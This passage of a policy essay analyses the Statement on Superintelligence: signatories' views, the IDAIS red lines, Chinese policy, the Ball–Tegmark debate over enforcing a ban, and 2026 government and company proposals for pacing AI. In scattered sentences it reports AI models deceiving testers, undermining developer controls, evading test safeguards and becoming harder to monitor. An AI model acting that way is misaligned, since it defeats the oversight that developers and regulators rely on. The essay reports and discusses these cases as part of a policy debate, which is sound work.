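The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human. Nobody has shown that current training methods reliably give models that aim. The theorem therefore supports a direction for research, but it would not help a company prove that its existing model is safe.

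### What Russell says about today's models

Russell did not think superintelligence was close when he signed the Statement. In December 2025 he told Whitworth that chatbots had probably reached "pretty much the plateau", because companies had used up all the high-quality text. A month later he told Handelsblatt that newer models, which combine a language model with a systematic search through possible reasoning steps, were closer to AGI, but that some essential ideas were probably still missing. He gave about a 25% chance that those ideas would arrive before the AI investment bubble burst.

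The plateau did not come, and in April 2026 Russell signed a joint text saying that leading AI systems could finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. He had been wrong about the pace, but his demand for proof did not depend on AGI being near. He expected someone to build it eventually even if the bubble burst, and he hoped a crash would give researchers a decade to work on safer designs.

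By February 2026 he had become more worried about what AI agents were doing. At a summit in New Delhi he said that humanity seemed to be losing control, and cited Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to each other. NDTV reported that some of them had invented a religion and proposed a language that humans could not read. These posts are weak evidence of a loss of control, since a model trained on human writing, including science fiction, can easily produce them without any plan behind them.

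OpenAI gave Russell a better example that autumn when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. "I think it's about time," he said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In the same interview, according to InternetUA, he called perfect alignment unattainable and regretted introducing the term in 2014. He also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and asked for compulsory government certification of models before they reach the market, as with passenger aircraft.

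Certification before sale is a weaker demand than the Statement's ban on development. It would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

### What Andrew Yao has said

Yao does not appear to have commented publicly on the Statement, so his reasons for signing can only be inferred from other things he has said and signed.

In a July 2025 interview, three months before the Statement, Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that safety was all the more important because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A computer scientist can prove, for example, that a sorting algorithm will put every possible list in order. Developers have no comparable theorem for how a large neural network will respond to a request that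 nobody has tried. Yao made his name in a field built on such proofs, so their absence would understandably trouble him. He also said that people worldwide could live better lives if governments and developers managed safety well.

Yao's concern about extreme risks goes back further. He was a lead author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems. According to TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024), he has also spoken about future systems that might carry out cyberattacks by themselves or help people make weapons of mass destruction.

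He does not oppose AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he urged researchers to adapt quickly to working in teams with it. *知名院士，发出警醒* (Wang, 2026) reports that he said even MIT and Tsinghua would stay at the forefront only if their staff and students did so. This advice does not contradict the Statement, although AI that does more of the research could also bring superintelligence sooner.

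### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao's most detailed commitments are in the joint texts of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. He founded it in 2023 with Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. The four founders and Hinton signed the texts from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

The scientists agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its developers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the burden of proof on developers, who might meet it with rigorous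 tests or with "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". It also asks governments to register the largest models and training runs.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, comes closest to the first condition of the Statement on Superintelligence. It would require developers to present a safety case before deploying a model above a certain level of capability. The document defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. The scientists wanted countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research into ways of checking each other's claims.

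By July 2025, when they met in Shanghai, the scientists believed that some existing systems had already shown an ability and a tendency to undermine their developers' controls. They asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that countries can verify, and research into AI that is safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. (Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive also signed.)

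None of these three texts calls for a general prohibition on superintelligence or makes public support a condition. The Statement therefore went further than what Yao had signed before, and his views on public support remain unknown. The next IDAIS text, which Yao, Russell and Bengio signed at the London meeting in April 2026, was more cautious still. It is mainly about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) recommends delaying the release of some models but mentions loss of control only briefly, as a future risk.

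### What the Chinese signatures show about Chinese policy

Yao signed the Statement as an individual, and his signature does not commit Tsinghua or the Chinese government. But he has founded four AI institutes since 2018, and President Xi Jinping publicly praised his work in 2024. A scientist in that position would probably not sign a text he expected the leadership to find unacceptable. His signature, along with those of Ya-Qin Zhang and the head of Z.ai, suggests that prominent people in China can openly support a prohibition, though not that the government agrees with them.

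Scientists like Yao have also had some influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's official AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and their later part in international meetings and statements. In July 2025, Yao and Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary, one of China's 24 most senior officials. Concordia AI reported that in the same week Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, publicly warned that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control.

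Official language has moved in the same direction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the US non-profit where Soares works, includes a call to ensure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI campaigns against superintelligence and was looking for encouraging quotations, so the selection is not balanced. But WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) says that AI must always remain under human control. A government could sincerely hold that view and still build a superintelligence it believed it could control.

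China has made less progress on binding rules. Russell points out that China makes developers submit their systems to government testing, while the United States does not. However, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, China's first national standards on AI security focused more on current harms than on risks from the most advanced systems, and the government seemed in no hurry to pass a general AI law. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that the new safety association includes leading experts but faces obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence.

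The Shanghai text may be a better guide to what Chinese institutions would accept. Its signatories include two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that helps write the country's AI standards, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. They endorsed safety checks and verifiable red lines without asking China to stop developing anything.

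## Objections to the prohibition and the replies to them

Unlike the Shanghai text, the Statement would require someone to stop developers, and its critics started there.

### Who would enforce it?

Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He called the Statement counterproductive. If countries do not coordinate, he argued, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. If they do coordinate, they will need a global body strong enough to stop everyone, which he thought would be worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, according to thezvi.

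Ball developed the argument in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted in November 2025. He said that researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it, and that they have to build at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that, which would give the group a monopoly. Ball's worst fear is a kind of medieval order in which a few people control AI and most others have little power over their own lives. He thinks licensing would make that more likely.

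The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared aim first and work out plans afterwards. He doubted that a ban would have to look the way Ball described, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Ball had said that nobody would enjoy signing a concrete version of the ban, and thezvi replied that few people would enjoy signing the alternative either, which is to build superintelligence as soon as anyone can.

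Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. The difference matters because a country that bans child labour protects its own children even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas a ban on superintelligence might protect nobody if even one country did not adopt it. So the comparison justifies leaving the Statement's terms undefined, but it does not show that a ban would work.

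In the debate, Tegmark gave a more practical answer, which was that a law would not need to define superintelligence. It would list the harms that society won't accept, and a company would have to convince independent experts that its system was very unlikely to cause them, much as drug makers have to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he said had injured more than 100,000 American babies. In fact, the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, and nearly all of the roughly 10,000 children it injured were born in other countries, which supports his argument better than his own account does.

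Ball objected that aviation regulators check parts and procedures, such as the materials in a turbine blade, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane won't crash. A general-purpose AI has no comparable list of parts. He also expected interest groups to take over the regulator. A regulator that could consider job losses might block a useful, safe model. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, since people had signed the Statement for very different reasons. The retired admiral Mike Mullen worried about loss of control, and Steve Bannon about American workers living on handouts.

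In his debate with Tegmark, Ball accepted that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst risks, because no company could pay for a pandemic, and said he might have supported a call for guarantees about how companies evaluate their models. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light rule, that a company must make a good quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the US government before launching it. This rule is much milder than the Statement's ban on development, and Ball remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement's text.

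Tegmark and Ball remained far apart on the danger. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI has no regulator like the FDA. He cited a calculation he made with three students, in which one popular method for supervising a superintelligence failed 92% of the time even on their most optimistic assumptions. That result covers only one method in a model, so it does not establish the overall risk. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Shapira concluded that each man's policy follows from his estimate of the risk. That is only partly right, since Ball could come to think AI far more dangerous and still fear a monopoly on it.

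### What governments have done

Governments have options other than creating a world body or leaving AI unregulated. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. But these measures restricted access to finished models. Stopping development everywhere would take the international cooperation that Ball doubted.

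Some of that cooperation seemed to be forming at the United Nations in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) described capable AI systems getting around the safeguards on their tests. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, which sought mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The next day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council, where Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

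President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also turned down calls for joint safety work with China, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a shared ban would need much more contact than that.

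At home, Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), responded to the UN meetings by asking each country to license both the development and the release of AI systems, halt recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. His proposal is a better answer to Ball than the child labour comparison, because countries could start without a world body. It would put real pressure on companies that need foreign customers, but very little on a government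 that builds superintelligence for its own use.

### How could research continue?

Ball told Alexander that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The clause about waiting until it is safe bothered him because he did not understand how existing research could continue under that condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the drafters meant the clause as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

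Ball worries that the prohibition is circular. It bars developers from building a superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe, but scientists might not be able to agree until somebody has built one. In partial reply, thezvi argued that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe and that developers should instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most technologies. Russell argues for much the same burden of proof, though the level of risk he would accept is extremely low.

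The Statement also leaves researchers free to study weaker systems. Some of the best support for this route comes from Dario Amodei, who opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the simple ones available then. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, Ball is right that safety research needs capable systems, but developers already have them. Some circularity remains, because however much people learn from weaker systems, someone would still have to build the first superintelligence without having tested one.

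Scientists are a long way from the consensus that the Statement requires. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. A UN-backed scientific panel had warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling". Researchers might agree fairly easily that the problem of control is unsolved, but they would find it much harder to agree that someone had solved it. A sizeable minority of doubters could keep the ban in place for decades.

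One reader of thezvi asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions. Probably none has. Tegmark replied in the debate that people could learn from their mistakes with fire and cars because they survived them, but that nobody proposes to sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and regulate them after the first accident. This is a good reason to require safety in advance, but not obviously a reason to require public enthusiasm as well.

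### Is superintelligence close enough to matter?

Yann LeCun thinks the whole industry is taking the wrong approach. A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. LeCun has argued that if each token has a small chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens but less than 0.01% for 10,000. He also thinks text is too limited a source to learn from. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train the largest models, and has learned from it how objects move and fall.

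In January 2026 LeCun told the Financial Times that language models were a dead end for superintelligence. By then he had left Meta to found a company that develops "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world and plan accordingly. He does not appear to have commented on the Statement. He objects to the method and the timetable, since he believes that machines will eventually surpass people. The Statement covers superintelligence built by any method, including world models.

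The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never corrects one. Today's models check their work and backtrack, and they complete software projects that take thousands of steps, which would be nearly impossible if the formula described them well. Progress has not stalled either. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. The estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is strong evidence against the idea that language models have reached their limit, but much weaker evidence against LeCun's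 claim that they understand the physical world poorly.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can easily check and its performance on open-ended ones. A system that was weak at open-ended tasks would not be superintelligent by the Statement's definition, however well it did mathematics. They also think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, so they would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient.

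thezvi replies to those who share LeCun's timetable that if superintelligence is many years away, a sensible ban would stop almost nothing until then, so sceptics have little reason to object. This holds only if lawmakers draw the line in the right place. Ball expected that by about 2030 a harmless system would have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and would beat everyone at programming and legal reasoning, and he feared that a ban would cover it. Trump has since made the drafting harder. Basu reported that on the day of the White House accord, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to put the new term into law. A carelessly worded ban on "superintelligence" could then cover ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

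### Should a careful developer stop alone?

Soon after the Statement came out, Tegmark wrote an online post dividing people who work on AI safety into two camps: those who think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible, and those who want nobody to race. An employee of a leading company had told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared it would affect his career, so Tegmark invited people in that position to promise to sign if enough of their colleagues did too.

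Some safety researchers who read the post disliked the choice. One favoured global coordination but also wanted safety work in case coordination fails, and did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop by itself. A researcher at OpenAI encouraged colleagues to sign if they wished and expected no reprisals against them, but declined to sign because the text was vague and a prohibition would probably drive development into secrecy. Another, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, would gladly have signed a statement with only the first condition, but did not want a poll or a vote to decide something so important, and mentioned Brexit.

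A prohibition would bind every developer, so the Statement does not call for anyone to stop alone. Someone could sign it and keep working at an AI company until the law changed. The objection that developers would work in secret is harder to answer, because a ban without inspections would give an advantage to whoever hid their work best.

Whether a careful company does more good by staying in the race depends on how much it speeds up the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with the first superintelligence and a careful one has a 5% chance. If the careful company quits, the risk is 20%. If it stays and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 12.5%, if nothing else changes. But competition might make the careless developer rush. If that developer's risk rises above 35%, the careful company would do more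 good by quitting, even if its own standards never slipped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better safety practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Amodei is not a neutral judge because he heads a leading company.

### What the companies and their staff asked for in 2026

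In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. By contrast, FLI had found only 15 current employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the Statement's signatories.

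The signatories of the July letter asked for much less than a prohibition. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to use the tools. They signed the letter even though its wording was, according to Fortune, careful and slightly vague, so vagueness alone probably does not explain why so few of them had signed the Statement.

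The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman later said companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, asked why companies needed Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). OpenAI's pause in training after the break-in shows that a company can stop for a while without permission. But when Amodei proposed common limits on the rate of progress in September, he noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without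 government support. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

Amodei's November plan turned these ideas into principles for a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation took four months to build, a 90-day wait would extend the cycle to seven months. Progress would slow by a little under half, but would still lead to superintelligence if the methods work. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

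There is no good evidence that the Statement caused this change of mind. Amodei attributed it to the much faster progress since the summer and to the Hugging Face break-in, and did not mention the Statement when explaining either reason.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, began from a very different starting point but also objected to letting the industry police itself, and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. But Sacks's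 remedy leaves the same companies to regulate themselves. The charge of regulatory capture is also much less convincing against the Statement, because its prohibition would cover the product that several of these companies hope to build.

OpenAI's leaders came closest to the Statement's approach. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Their proposal would be a conditional prohibition in stages, but it would not require a public vote or a scientific consensus.

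Their plan also includes a possible way to measure where the line is, which FLI never supplied. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score means better prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also warned that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Bengio considers a source of the danger.
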